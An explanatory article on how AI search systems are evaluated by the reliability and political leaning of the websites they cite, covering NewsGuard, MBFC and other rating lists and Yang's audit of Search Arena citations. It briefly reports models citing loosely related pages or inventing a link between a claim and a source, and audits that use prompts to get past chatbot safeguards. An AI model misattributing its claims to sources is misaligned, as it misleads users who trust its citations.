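# Domain-level source ratings such as NewsGuard as a measure of information reliability in AI evaluation

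## Why AI systems are judged by the websites they cite

Domain-level source ratings are reliability scores for whole websites rather than individual pages. A domain is a website's registered name, such as reuters.com, and its score summarizes the general journalistic practice of the outlet that publishes there. Researchers studying misinformation on social media were the first to use such scores on a large scale. Evaluators now apply them to AI search systems, which are language models that retrieve web pages and cite them in their answers. The evaluator collects a system's answers, looks up the score of each website they cite, and reports how many of the citations go to reliable outlets. That figure is a proxy for the reliability of the answers themselves, which is hard to measure directly.

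Interest in which websites AI systems cite has grown as more people use these systems. About 10% of consumers used AI chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to a Reuters Institute survey cited in Stelter's June 2026 CNN report, *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a shift from navigation, where people pick from a list of sources, to synthesis, where they read a single answer. Few readers then go on to the sources. In a Pew analysis cited in the paper, Google users clicked a traditional result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did.

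### How an answer gets its citations

Google's developer documentation describes how its Gemini models use web search. An application passes the user's question to the model, which determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, the model generates and runs one or more search queries, processes the results and writes a reply. The reply comes with a record linking parts of its text to web sources.

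In Google's example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship, and the model answers in two sentences. Google's record links the first, which reports Spain's 2–1 win over England in the final, to a source labelled aljazeera.com. It links the second, which says this was Spain's record fourth title, to both aljazeera.com and uefa.com. Evaluators work from records like this one. The web address Google stores for each source points to one of its own servers, and the publisher's domain appears in a separate title field, so anyone who took the domain from the address would look up Google every time instead of the publisher.

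According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into targeted queries for outside search providers, and it may send narrower ones after seeing the first results. A question about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", followed by a search for one named compound. The domains in the final answer therefore depend on the model's queries, the search provider's ranking and what the model selects from the results. A reliability figure for those domains reflects all three, so a poor figure does not show which one is at fault. OpenAI also warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open a source and check that it supports the answer.

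### What a domain list contains

A domain list gives each domain a reliability score, a political label or both. The political label may be a leaning score, which places the outlet on a left-right scale. NewsGuard, whose journalists score outlets from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, sells one of the best-known lists. In June 2026, NewsGuard (2026) reported a total of more than 36,000 news sources and counted 12,000 news and information sites as reliable. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) labels outlets for both factual reporting and political leaning. Every page a model cites from an outlet gets the same score, whether it is a wire report or an opinion column.

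Several recent audits of AI search rely on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). Aral and colleagues applied them to 2.8 million AI and traditional search results from 24,000 queries across 243 countries. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) uses them for both credibility and political leaning. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) combines MBFC ratings of about 8,000 domains with its own categories for sites such as government pages and social media.

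NewsGuard's ratings are also used alongside and within AI products. Since May 2026, a browser extension from NewsGuard (2026) has shown scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite, such as 15 out of 100 for the Russian state news agency TASS. The company also runs a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, that answers only from outlets it rates as reliable, and NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* offers the ratings to AI developers for training and for filtering what their models retrieve. This creates a risk of circular evaluation. An evaluator who scored NewsGuard AI with NewsGuard's own list would find only reliable sources, because the company built the chatbot to use no others. A chatbot whose developer had filtered its search results with the same list would have much the same advantage.

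### Why evaluators look up outlets instead of reading pages

AI systems are judged by the websites they cite mainly because checking every cited page by hand would take too long. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations. At five minutes per page, one person would need about 30,500 hours to do this, or some fifteen years of full-time work. A computer can match the same citations against a list of domains in minutes.

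Language models can do some of the reading, but this has also been expensive. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered the conversations that Yang later analysed, and used a model to check whether cited pages supported the statements beside them. Because many pages were hard to scrape and the model calls were costly, they ran the check on roughly 800 of the 24,069 conversations, about 3%.

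Misinformation researchers faced the same problem earlier. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, point out that professional fact-checkers can assess only a small fraction of what people post each day. Researchers in many fields therefore rated the outlet instead. Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026), in *Friends as Sensors*, applied NewsGuard scores to the links in two collections totaling about 58 million tweets. They chose domain-level scores because classifying the content itself is hard to scale and open to adversarial manipulation. They also value the method's consistency. Two evaluators who use the same list from the same date will give the same link the same score, while two people judging the content might not.

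All of this work rests on the premise, stated by Lin and colleagues, that journalistic standards differ systematically across news domains, so that an outlet like Reuters generally produces better content than one like Infowars. This premise suits research that compares averages. If one group of users shares far more links to low-rated outlets than another, a few good articles on bad sites will hardly change the comparison, provided that these exceptions are about equally common in both groups. The premise is much weaker when applied to a single link. Lin and colleagues concede that domain ratings treat everything an outlet publishes as equal in quality, which is rarely and perhaps never true, but they accept the loss of precision to keep the method workable. Angermaier and colleagues also caution that NewsGuard scores do not measure the accuracy of individual articles.

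### From an outlet's score to a true answer

Using source ratings to evaluate AI systems requires more assumptions than using them to study social media. Someone who shares a link passes on the article itself, so a researcher only has to infer the article's reliability from the outlet's rating. An AI search system writes its own sentences and puts the link beside them. An evaluator who infers the truth of those sentences from the outlet's rating makes four assumptions, each of which needs testing.

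1. The score describes the outlet correctly. The raters must have judged its practice well, and the rating must still fit the outlet at the time of the answer.
2. The cited article is as good as its outlet. Lin and colleagues note that low-rated sites often republish material from better ones such as the Associated Press, and that a highly rated newspaper can run slanted pieces. Checking this takes an article-level label, a judgement that somebody makes by reading the page.
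3. The article supports the statement it accompanies. The usual term for this is groundedness. An accurate report on a Euro 2024 semi-final, on a well-rated site, would be no evidence for the score in the final. Miroyan and colleagues found real cases of this kind, in which models cited loosely related pages or made up a connection.
4. An answer whose statements have such support is true. The article may itself be wrong or out of date, and the answer may omit something essential or add claims without any citation.

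In the research behind Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible, yet the chatbots still did poorly at fact-checking. The presence of citations is no better a guide to accuracy, since *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a dissociation between how often chatbots cite sources and how accurate they are.

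Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 95% of a system's citations go to outlets with good and deserved scores, that 90% of the articles cited there are sound, and that 70% of the sound articles support the statement beside them. An evaluator who checked only the outlet ratings would report 95%, but only about 60% of all citations (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70) would lead from a well-rated outlet to a sound article that supports the statement. Citations to poorly rated outlets could add at most five percentage points.

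Evaluators who check whether sources support an answer still have reason to score the outlets. Vykopal and colleagues measure the two separately because an answer can agree with its sources in every detail while those sources are disinformation. A groundedness check alone would pass such an answer, but a domain list can flag it if the list includes the site.

### Yang's audit of AI search

Yang's study applies the whole procedure on a large scale, using conversations from Search Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models side by side and can vote for the better one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations from 11,650 users in 136 countries, with about 58% of the prompts in English. Most earlier audits used queries that researchers wrote or simulated. Real questions better reflect what people encounter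 when they use these systems, but the evaluator cannot control the subject, and many of these questions had little to do with news. Simple factual lookups made up only 19.3% of the prompts.

Yang audited 12 of the site's 13 models, leaving out a version of Gemini that had no web search. Four were from OpenAI, five from Perplexity and three from Google. OpenAI's entries used GPT-4o models, and Google's used Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Both companies have since released several newer generations, so the audit's percentages describe the models in use in the spring of 2025.

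Yang first reduced each of the 366,087 cited addresses to its domain, which left 83,533 different domains. Yang then used a list of news domains, which Yang had compiled from NewsGuard, MBFC, two media directories and several academic datasets, to identify 1,795 of them as news outlets. These outlets make up 2.1% of the domains and received 32,865 citations, or 9.0% of the total.

Yang then looked up scores for the domains' quality and political leaning. The quality scores came from the aggregate rating by Lin and colleagues, who combined several lists into a single score per domain. The political scores came from DomainDemo, a dataset of links shared by more than 1.5 million Twitter users. Its makers matched those users to US voter registration records, so the score reflects who shares an outlet's pages, not what the pages contain. Yang used cut-off values to sort both sets of scores into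 categories. Coverage, the share of domains or citations that have a score, differs a good deal between the two.

| | Quality lookup | Leaning lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the scores | Lin and colleagues | DomainDemo |
| Scale | 0 (lowest quality) to 1 (highest) | −1 (mostly Democratic sharers) to +1 (mostly Republican sharers) |
| Cut-offs | 0.5 | −0.33 and 0.33 |
| Coverage of news domains | 71.5% | 91.7% |
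| Coverage of news citations | 80.8% | 98.6% |

According to Yang's counts for each model, Perplexity's systems produced about 70% of all citations, because they attach many more links to each answer than OpenAI's do. A single figure for the whole dataset would mostly describe Perplexity, so Yang reports the main results by provider.

Most of the citations are not included in either lookup. About 10% go to social media, others go to government, academic or technology sites, and 60.1% go to domains that Yang left unclassified. Only 9.0% go to news outlets, and the quality scores cover 80.8% of those, or about 7% of all citations.

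## How reliability scores are assigned

The quality scores in an audit such as Yang's are based on the judgments of people who read websites and assess them against a set of criteria. Rating organizations differ in which criteria they use, how much weight they give each one, and whether they let publishers respond. NewsGuard applies the same nine criteria to every news site it scores.

### How NewsGuard chooses and reviews a site

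NewsGuard first uses data services that track online activity to list the sources behind about 95% of the news and information that people read and share online in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. Its staff then add influential sites with smaller audiences, small sites that ask for a rating, new domains that a known site has moved to, and unknown sites whose stories suddenly spread. A missing rating means that NewsGuard has not reviewed the site yet, and the company warns against inferring anything else from it. The list may cover a much smaller share of the pages an AI search system cites, because the system can cite little-visited pages from any country.

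An analyst trained in journalism assesses the site against the nine criteria, looks into its ownership and financing, and drafts a "Nutrition Label", a written report that explains the score with examples. If the site seems likely to fail any criterion, NewsGuard contacts the publisher before publishing the label and includes any comment in it. At least one senior editor and the company's two co-chief executives review every label, according to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*. Publishers who still disagree with the rating can file a complaint, which NewsGuard posts online.

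By NewsGuard's count, more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. A site that starts naming its owner and editor can gain 12.5 points without changing any articles. The corrections criterion is harder to meet, because a site that corrects errors only when NewsGuard points them out still fails it.

Ratings also go out of date, so NewsGuard refreshes them. *What is NewsGuard and how does it work* (News Literacy Matters, 2019) reported that it did so every three months. NewsGuard now aims to refresh each rating at least once a year, and sooner after a change of ownership or a controversy. The company says it has hired some 50 journalists as analysts and rates more than 35,000 sources. At one refresh per source per year, each analyst would handle about 700 a year, or roughly three every working day, so most refreshes probably take much less work than a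 first review.

### The nine criteria and their weights

The weights below come from NewsGuard's criteria, last updated on 14 April 2026. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points | One reason a site might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | States as fact what abundant scientific evidence contradicts |
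| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Regularly quotes false claims without saying they are false |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 | Shows no sign of at least one correction a year |
| Handles news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | Often uses opinionated language in news stories |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Often runs headlines that do not match the article |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Does not clearly identify its owner |
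| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Mixes sponsored articles with news |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | Gives readers no way to raise editorial issues |
| Names content creators | 5 | Signs articles with first names or pseudonyms |

NewsGuard groups the first five criteria under credibility (75 points) and the other four under transparency (25 points). If NewsGuard decides that a criterion does not apply to a site, the site still receives the points, so a site without advertising gets the 7.5 points for labelling ads. The company concedes that all-or-nothing marking can make scores less precise, but says that partial points are not feasible when people rate thousands of sites.

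The criterion with the most weight depends on judgement. A site fails it if NewsGuard believes visitors risk being significantly misled on important topics. Minor errors do not count against the site, nor do serious errors that it corrects quickly and openly. In opinion pieces, only false statements of fact count.

The total places a site in one of five bands. A score of 100 means "High Credibility", 75 to 99 "Generally Credible", and 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions". NewsGuard describes sites with lower scores as unreliable, labeling them "Proceed with Caution" from 40 to 59 and "Proceed with Maximum Caution" from 0 to 39. It used to give sites a green icon if they scored at least 60 and a red one if they scored lower, before announcing in its *Note to Users* that its browser extension would show the score instead. Satire sites and platforms that mainly host users' own posts get a description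 but no score, so an evaluator who recorded their missing scores as zeros would be rating them as the least reliable news sites.

### What a passing score can hide

A site that fails the false-content criterion should usually fail the one on responsible reporting too, because NewsGuard lists the first failure among the reasons for the second. If it fails only these two, it loses 40 points and scores exactly 60. An evaluator using the usual cut-off of 60 would therefore count it as reliable, although NewsGuard had found that it publishes false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level. In the rare case that a site failed only the false-content criterion, it would score 78 and rank as "Generally Credible".

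Such sites are probably uncommon. To stay at 60, a site would have to pass all seven other criteria, including the one on corrections, which it can fail by repeatedly leaving significantly false claims uncorrected. Even so, NewsGuard excludes from its own chatbot any source that promotes provably false claims, whatever its score, along with sources that score below 60 and sources run by hostile foreign adversaries. An evaluator can apply a similar rule, since the data described in NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* include the result for each criterion as well as the total score.

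Conversely, suppose a site publishes nothing false, sources its stories well, writes fair headlines and names its writers. But it has issued no corrections, mixes opinion into its news, conceals its owner, leaves its advertising unlabelled and names no editor. It would score 22 + 18 + 10 + 5 = 55 points, so NewsGuard would call it unreliable and rank it below the site with the false content.

A site's score depends on which of the nine criteria it fails as well as how many. News Literacy Matters noted that Fox News's website had a green rating in 2019 despite failing three. Under the current weights, a site that fails three can score anywhere from 47.5 to 82.5 points. Small differences between high scores may have little to do with accuracy. An outlet that withholds its journalists' names to protect them from danger scores 95 instead of 100 even if it meets every other criterion, which NewsGuard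 acknowledges as a weakness of its system.

### Media Bias/Fact Check's two ratings

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) finds sources through its own research and user submissions. Its *Methodology* requires a reviewer to look at at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, and more when a source is large or inconsistent. Contractors and volunteers may contribute research, but one primary editor makes the final decision.

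The rating for factual reporting runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), and MBFC calculates it from four marks on the same scale:

Factual score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

In MBFC's example, a source with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 scores 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which falls in the "Mixed" range of 4.5 to 6.4. Only a score of 0 is rated "Very High". Scores above 0 and up to 1.9 are "High", and scores from 2.0 to 4.4 are "Mostly Factual". "Low" begins at 6.5 and "Very Low" at 8.5.

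MBFC's mark for failed fact checks rises by one for each uncorrected failure in the past five years, up to ten. MBFC relies mainly on fact-checkers affiliated with the International Fact-Checking Network, and adds cases of misinformation that it documents itself. It does not adjust the count for how much an outlet publishes or how closely fact-checkers watch it. A small site can therefore have a clean record only because nobody checks it. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, had the same difficulty with its *Consensus Credibility Scores* project. The project's technical appendix notes that the BBC appears over 100 times in its database of rated pages, partly because the BBC publishes so much.

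Under MBFC's formula alone, a source with ten failed fact checks and perfect marks for everything else would score 4.0, or "Mostly Factual". Such a source is unlikely, and MBFC can also put an outlet in a separate "Questionable" category. But the formula lets good disclosure offset false claims, much as NewsGuard's does.

MBFC introduced this formula in January 2025 and applies it to new reviews and re-reviews. Older ratings stay in the database until MBFC re-reviews the outlet, so two outlets rated "High" may have earned that rating under different rules.

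Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) also publishes a credibility rating, which evaluators can confuse with its rating for factual reporting. An outlet receives up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for being close to the political centre, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years. MBFC deducts 1 or 2 points if the outlet's country restricts the press. A total of 6 or more means high credibility. An outlet with "Mixed" factual reporting can reach 7 points if it is centrist, popular and old (1 + 3 + 2 + 1), while a newer, little-read partisan site with "High" factual reporting gets 4 (3 + 1), which is medium credibility.

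The totals in Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*, from July 2026, suggest that the choice between its credibility and factual ratings matters in practice. MBFC gave high credibility to 6,000 sources but a "High" or "Very High" factual rating to only 5,363, so at least 637 highly credible sources must have a lower factual rating. It gave low credibility to 3,160 sources but a "Low" or "Very Low" factual rating to only 1,365, a gap of about 1,800. An evaluation that reports "MBFC ratings" without saying which rating it used omits a choice that could change its result.

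### What the two sets of criteria measure

*NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, Horne and Adali, 2019), which presents a dataset of 713,000 news articles from 194 outlets, describes eight bodies that assess news sources. Its descriptions show how much NewsGuard and MBFC once differed. NewsGuard already had nine yes-or-no labels that added up to 100. MBFC averaged numerical marks in four categories: biased wording and headlines, factual accuracy and sourcing, choice of stories, and political affiliation. Most of these categories concern slant, and NewsGuard has no criterion for political affiliation.

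The factual scores of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) are more alike today than they used to be. Both give a quarter of the weight to transparency, though only NewsGuard includes the labelling of advertising in that quarter. False claims count for more at MBFC, where failed fact checks make up 40% of the score, while NewsGuard assigns 22 points out of 100 to false content. NewsGuard gives a separate 12.5 points for corrections, while MBFC disregards errors that the outlet has corrected. One-sidedness makes up 10% of MBFC's score. NewsGuard penalizes it mainly when an outlet conceals its point of view or cherry-picks facts in its news.

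Most of either score therefore concerns how an outlet works and what it discloses. It makes sense to include these criteria because fact checks cover only the articles that somebody chose to check, while an outlet's sourcing and correction habits should also affect the rest. But an outlet can lose points for hiding its owner even when its articles are accurate.

### Other reliability lists

Ad Fontes Media rates articles first and derives the outlet's score from them. Three analysts, who identify as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning, each read an article and score it. They then compare scores in a video call, adjust them if necessary, and average them. The company's white paper, *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021), sets out a reliability scale from 0 to 64. The outlet's score is a weighted average of its article scores, in which low-quality and highly biased articles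 pull the score down further.

By 2026, Ad Fontes Media's analysts had rated 94,600 articles and programmes and fully rated 4,770 sources, according to the company's *Methodology*, or about 20 items per source. Because some popular outlets have several hundred, many others must have fewer than 20, and Ad Fontes describes its samples as small. It picks the articles that a website features most prominently, so the sample does not represent the old archive pages that an AI search system may cite. The weighting formula is proprietary, so outsiders could not recalculate an outlet's score even if they had all the article ratings.

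The Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources contains no ratings of its own. Its compiler, Barrett Golding, selects sites that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates as low in credibility and classes as questionable or as devoted to conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. A site's presence on both lists therefore reflects a single judgement by MBFC. The index used MBFC's factual ratings until October 2022 and now uses its credibility ratings. Iffy.news states that political leaning is not a factor, but this is hard to reconcile with its choice of data, because MBFC includes extreme bias in its description of questionable sources.

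Wikipedia's list of perennial sources summarizes volunteer editors' repeated discussions about whether an outlet is suitable as a source, and may class the outlet as reliable, unreliable or without consensus. Science Feedback found 685 domains on the English-language list and 183 on the French one. Outlets are listed because editors kept disagreeing about them, so the list is not a representative sample of news outlets. Its ratings also apply to use in an encyclopedia, and the written summaries contain reservations that a single label leaves out.

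Science Feedback covers more domains than any of these except NewsGuard by combining existing lists. It converts each list to a scale from 0 to 1 and then takes a plain average of the scores that each domain has received. The result, described in Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, covers 24,118 domains. The ingredients vary a great deal:

- MBFC's "Mixed" becomes 0.4 and its "High" becomes 0.8.
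- Every domain on certain national blacklists gets 0.
- An outlet gets 1 from a Reuters Institute survey if at least half of the respondents trust it and fewer than a quarter distrust it. That measures reputation with the public.
- All 6,246 entries in a ranking of research centres get 1, although nobody assessed what those centres publish online.

To score a domain from its fact-checked pages, Science Feedback gives it 2 penalty points for each page that fact-checkers found false, offsets these with credit for true ones, and divides the total by the site's monthly visitors in millions. Suppose two sites each have six false pages and no other fact-checked pages, for 12 points. The site with 10 million monthly visitors scores 1.2, which converts to a credibility of 0.25, while the site with 300 million scores 0.04, which converts to a perfect 1. Dividing by traffic corrects for the closer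 scrutiny that popular sites attract, but it can also give them high credibility despite several false pages.

Averaging ratings does not make the raters independent. Science Feedback uses Ad Fontes scores twice, once directly and once through the aggregate rating by Lin and colleagues.

| List | What the rater judges | Scale | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Outlet, on nine criteria | 0 to 100 | Over 35,000 sources | Paid licence, cheaper for research |
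| Media Bias/Fact Check | Outlet, on fact checks and practice | Six factual levels, three credibility levels | 9,850 active sources | Public pages, paid data service |
| Ad Fontes Media | Articles, then averaged | 0 to 64 | 4,770 fully rated sources | Paid licence for full data |
| Iffy.news | Nothing new; selects from MBFC | Listed or not | Varies with MBFC | Free, open licence |
| Wikipedia's perennial sources | Outlets that editors often discuss | Mostly three classes | 685 domains in English | Public |
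| Science Feedback | Nothing new at outlet level; averages other lists | 0 to 1 | 24,118 domains | Free on request for public-interest projects |

### Access and replication

In 2019 NewsGuard's ratings were free, and Nørregaard and colleagues could include them in a public dataset. NewsGuard now sells personal access for $4.95 a month and requires a commercial licence for commercial use. A company would need a commercial licence to test its own chatbot, while researchers at universities and nonprofits can get the data at a low cost under special licences.

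Ad Fontes Media charges universities and nonprofits $3,600 a year for outlet scores, according to its *B2B Data Products & Licensing*. Its analysts' article ratings would be more useful for checking individual citations, but they have no research price, and the cheapest licence that includes them costs $12,000. The company's business data also cover more than 14,000 sources, about three times the number it counts as fully rated. Machine-learning models score about 150,000 articles a day, while people score 40 to 50. Before buying, an evaluator should ask which scores are based on human reading, because otherwise one model's judgement could become the standard for rating the sources another model cites.

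Anyone can read Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) reviews online. For bulk use, *MBFC’s Data API* describes a limited service for research and small projects, and commercial access that is priced individually. Users may not resell or redistribute the limited service.

Because of these licence terms, Science Feedback could not obtain the full Ad Fontes list and used a public subset of 284 domains. Anyone repeating a published audit may have to buy the same list, and its scores may have changed since the audit. Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing every cited domain with its number of citations, along with the name of the list, the column they used and the date of their snapshot. Readers with a licence can then redo the lookup, and others can try a free list. Before signing a licence, evaluators should check whether they may publish the domain scores themselves.

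### NewsGuard's commercial interests

NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI companies, tests their chatbots and competes with them. Each activity gives it an interest in the others. In July 2023, it offered developers a confidential "Misinformation Risk Audit" for a nominal fee, creditable towards a later licence for its data (NewsGuard, 2023). A poor result would strengthen the case for buying the data. NewsGuard also publishes regular audits of leading chatbots on a page that advertises paid testing for AI companies.

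Since June 2026, those chatbots have also competed with NewsGuard AI, which costs $6 a month after a free period. In the launch announcement, NewsGuard promoted the product by citing its own audits, in which the top 11 models spread false claims on controversial topics 35% of the time. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts take 10 claims they know to be false and present each one to a chatbot in three ways. They ask a neutral question, ask for details as if the claim were true, and pose as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the model's safeguards. The 35% is therefore not an error rate for ordinary news questions. NewsGuard selects the claims, writes the prompts and grades the answers.

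NewsGuard defends the harsher prompts as "a feature, not a bug" in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, because some real users have an agenda or want to spread propaganda. When others repeat an audit and get different results, the company attributes the differences to changes in the models and in what is available online. It also offers researchers newer claims and prompts to test. The explanation is reasonable for systems that search the web, but it means that nobody can fully check an old audit by rerunning it.

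NewsGuard responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by saying that it takes no fees from the publishers it rates and that its business depends on being trustworthy. It also says that every editorial employee signs an ethics policy and that analysts must not rate publications in which they have a conflict. These rules address publishers' fees and the interests of individual staff, but they do not change the company's position as a supplier, tester and competitor of AI developers.

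NewsGuard shares revenue equally with the news publishers that its chatbot, NewsGuard AI, cites, and some partners receive half of the subscription income from customers they bring in. A publisher whose score falls below 60 now loses access to that money, and NewsGuard may lose a partner that recruits subscribers. NewsGuard therefore has a financial reason to keep its partners' scores at 60 or higher, although there is no evidence that this has influenced a rating.

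Tests that involve NewsGuard do not always turn out badly for its competitors. In August 2026 NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with two NewsGuard researchers on 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives. NPR analysed the chatbots' answers itself, with the help of NewsGuard's fact checks, and reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

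Choosing another rater would avoid some of these conflicts, but Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media also market their data for use in AI products.

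## Scoring political leaning and testing the ratings for political bias

Evaluators use the leaning scores in domain lists to check whether an AI search system favours one political side in the sources it cites. NewsGuard's critics accuse it of giving conservative outlets lower reliability scores because of their politics.

### Judging the content or the audience

Editorial methods judge what an outlet publishes. Reviewers at Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) place each outlet on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. AllSides, an American company, combines reviews by editors of differing politics with surveys in which readers rate articles without knowing who published them. NewsGuard labels some outlets as left- or right-leaning but does not count this in their scores. All these ratings depend on where the raters place the political centre, which differs between countries and moves over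 time.

Audience methods infer an outlet's leaning from the people who share it rather than from its content. DomainDemo, which Yang used, is a dataset of Twitter users matched to voter records. It scores more than 129,000 domains this way, from −1 for those shared mostly by Democrats to +1 for those shared mostly by Republicans.

One common formula for a score of this kind is:

Leaning = (r − d) / (r + d)

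Here r is the percentage of Republicans in the panel who shared the site, and d is the percentage of Democrats. If 2% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats shared it, the site would score (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or 0.33. If DomainDemo's scores work roughly this way, Yang's cut-offs of −0.33 and 0.33 make the centre wide, because an outlet stays in it until members of one party are about twice as likely to share it as members of the other.

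The New York Times, CNN and the Guardian all fall within it, but AllSides and MBFC have long placed the New York Times and the Guardian left of centre. The ratings differ because the methods measure different things. A large newspaper can have a liberal editorial page and still attract many Republican sharers, some of whom post its articles to attack them. A site with no political content can also get a partisan score if its readers are young or live in big cities. For example, Yang's left-leaning outlets include Know Your Meme, a website that explains internet jokes.

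DomainDemo's scores agree closely with those of MBFC, AllSides and several academic datasets, according to Yang. The methods therefore put outlets in a similar order, but they may still disagree on which outlets are centrist. If one list scored every outlet 0.3 further to the left than another, the two would still correlate perfectly.

The US scale fits foreign outlets badly. Yang's labels put the Chinese portal sina.com.cn on the left and its competitors sohu.com and 163.com in the centre, although all three publish under the same state censorship. The labels reflect which Americans share links to each portal, not Chinese politics. The French newspaper Le Monde and Spain's El País are also labelled left-leaning. Many people in France and Spain would agree, but the score can't be used to confirm this, because Americans who read foreign newspapers are an unusual group. For a site such as rbc.ru,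 a Russian business publication also labelled left-leaning, the score is probably also based on few American sharers.

An evaluator whose system answers questions from many countries should therefore report the political leaning of US outlets separately, or find a list whose raters know each country's politics.

### Yang's leaning results

Yang used the ±0.33 cut-offs to sort the news citations from each provider's models. The table gives the percentages as printed in the study's text, with their sums added.

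| Provider | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| Google | 26.3% | 75.2% | 0.8% | 102.3% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 72.8% | 1.2% | 97.6% |

The rows for Google and Perplexity do not add up to 100%. Swapping their centre figures brings the sums to 99.9% and 100.0%, so the two figures were probably swapped by mistake in the text. The left and right figures are unaffected.

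Yang concludes that all three model families show "a pronounced left-leaning bias". Perplexity's models cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, Google's 33 times and OpenAI's 48 times. None of the providers has a right-leaning site among its 20 most-cited news outlets.

However, Yang's later description of the sources as leaning heavily in one direction is misleading, because at least 72.8% of each provider's citations went to outlets in the centre. Yang also points out that left-leaning and centre sources together received over 98% of citations, but centre and right-leaning sources together received 74% to 86%. Because the centre is so large, adding it to either side produces a high total whether or not a system is biased.

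The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of the providers. OpenAI's models have the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning citations, but the smallest share of left-leaning citations. The ratio is unstable when one side is close to zero. If OpenAI's right-leaning share had been 0.6% instead of 0.3%, its ratio would have halved. The difference between the shares is a better summary, at 14.2 percentage points for OpenAI, 22.4 for Perplexity and 25.5 for Google.

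These results can also depend heavily on how a few outlets are labelled. The Associated Press alone received 12.2% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and it counts as centrist under Yang's cut-offs. If it were labelled left of centre, OpenAI's left-leaning share would rise from 14.5% to almost 27%. Foreign outlets, which fit these labels poorly, also affect the results. Among the left-leaning sites in each provider's top 20, outlets based outside the United States account for 64% of the citations at OpenAI, 78% at Perplexity and 82% at Google. The top-20 lists cover between 28.5% and 67.3% of all news citations, so the proportion may be different among less-cited sites.

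Yang tried to rule out that users' questions caused the pattern. Using 9,098 answers to English-language questions, Yang regressed the percentage of left- or right-leaning citations on the provider, the user's country, the type and topic of question, and other variables. After accounting for the other variables, Google's models still cited more left-leaning outlets than Perplexity's, and OpenAI's cited fewer. This is evidence that the providers differ for reasons other than their users' questions.

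It is weaker evidence of an overall bias. Yang relies on the regression's intercepts, which are 18.5% for left-leaning citations and 2.5% for right-leaning ones. An intercept is the model's prediction when every variable equals zero, including the number of citations in the answer. The intercepts therefore describe an answer without citations, but the regression includes only answers with at least one. The control variables also don't include how many suitable pages each side had published.

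### What would a neutral system cite?

To call a system biased, an evaluator needs a baseline, which is the mix of sources an unbiased system would have cited for the same questions. Yang's study does not include one. Several baselines are possible, each based on a different idea of neutrality.

| Baseline | What counts as neutral | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | As many left-leaning as right-leaning citations | Assumes that both sides publish equally many useful pages |
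| Audience share | Citations in proportion to readership | Popular outlets may not cover the question |
| Conventional search | The mix that a search engine returns for the same queries | The search engine may lean as well |
| Suitable pages | The mix among pages that answer the question and come from reliable outlets | Depends on politically fair reliability scores |

The conventional-search baseline is the easiest to apply. Yang describes a study in which Jaidka and Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 queries from 11 countries with elections to Google News and an AI search tool. The AI tool, which combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a news service, used slightly less left-leaning sources than Google News did. Earlier audits had also found more left-leaning than right-leaning sources in Google's results. Much of the asymmetry in AI systems that build on search engines may therefore come from those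 engines, though that would not make it neutral.

A system with no political bias can still cite one side more often if that side publishes more of the relevant pages. Suppose that 1,000 pages from reliable outlets could answer a set of questions, with 250 from left-leaning outlets, 700 from centrist ones and 50 from right-leaning ones. A system that picked among these pages at random would cite left-leaning outlets five times as often as right-leaning ones. Its left-leaning share of 25% would be close to the 26.3% that Yang found for Google, but its right-leaning share of 5% would be well above Google's 0.8%. An evaluator using this baseline would conclude that Google's models cite the left about as often as they should and the right much too rarely.

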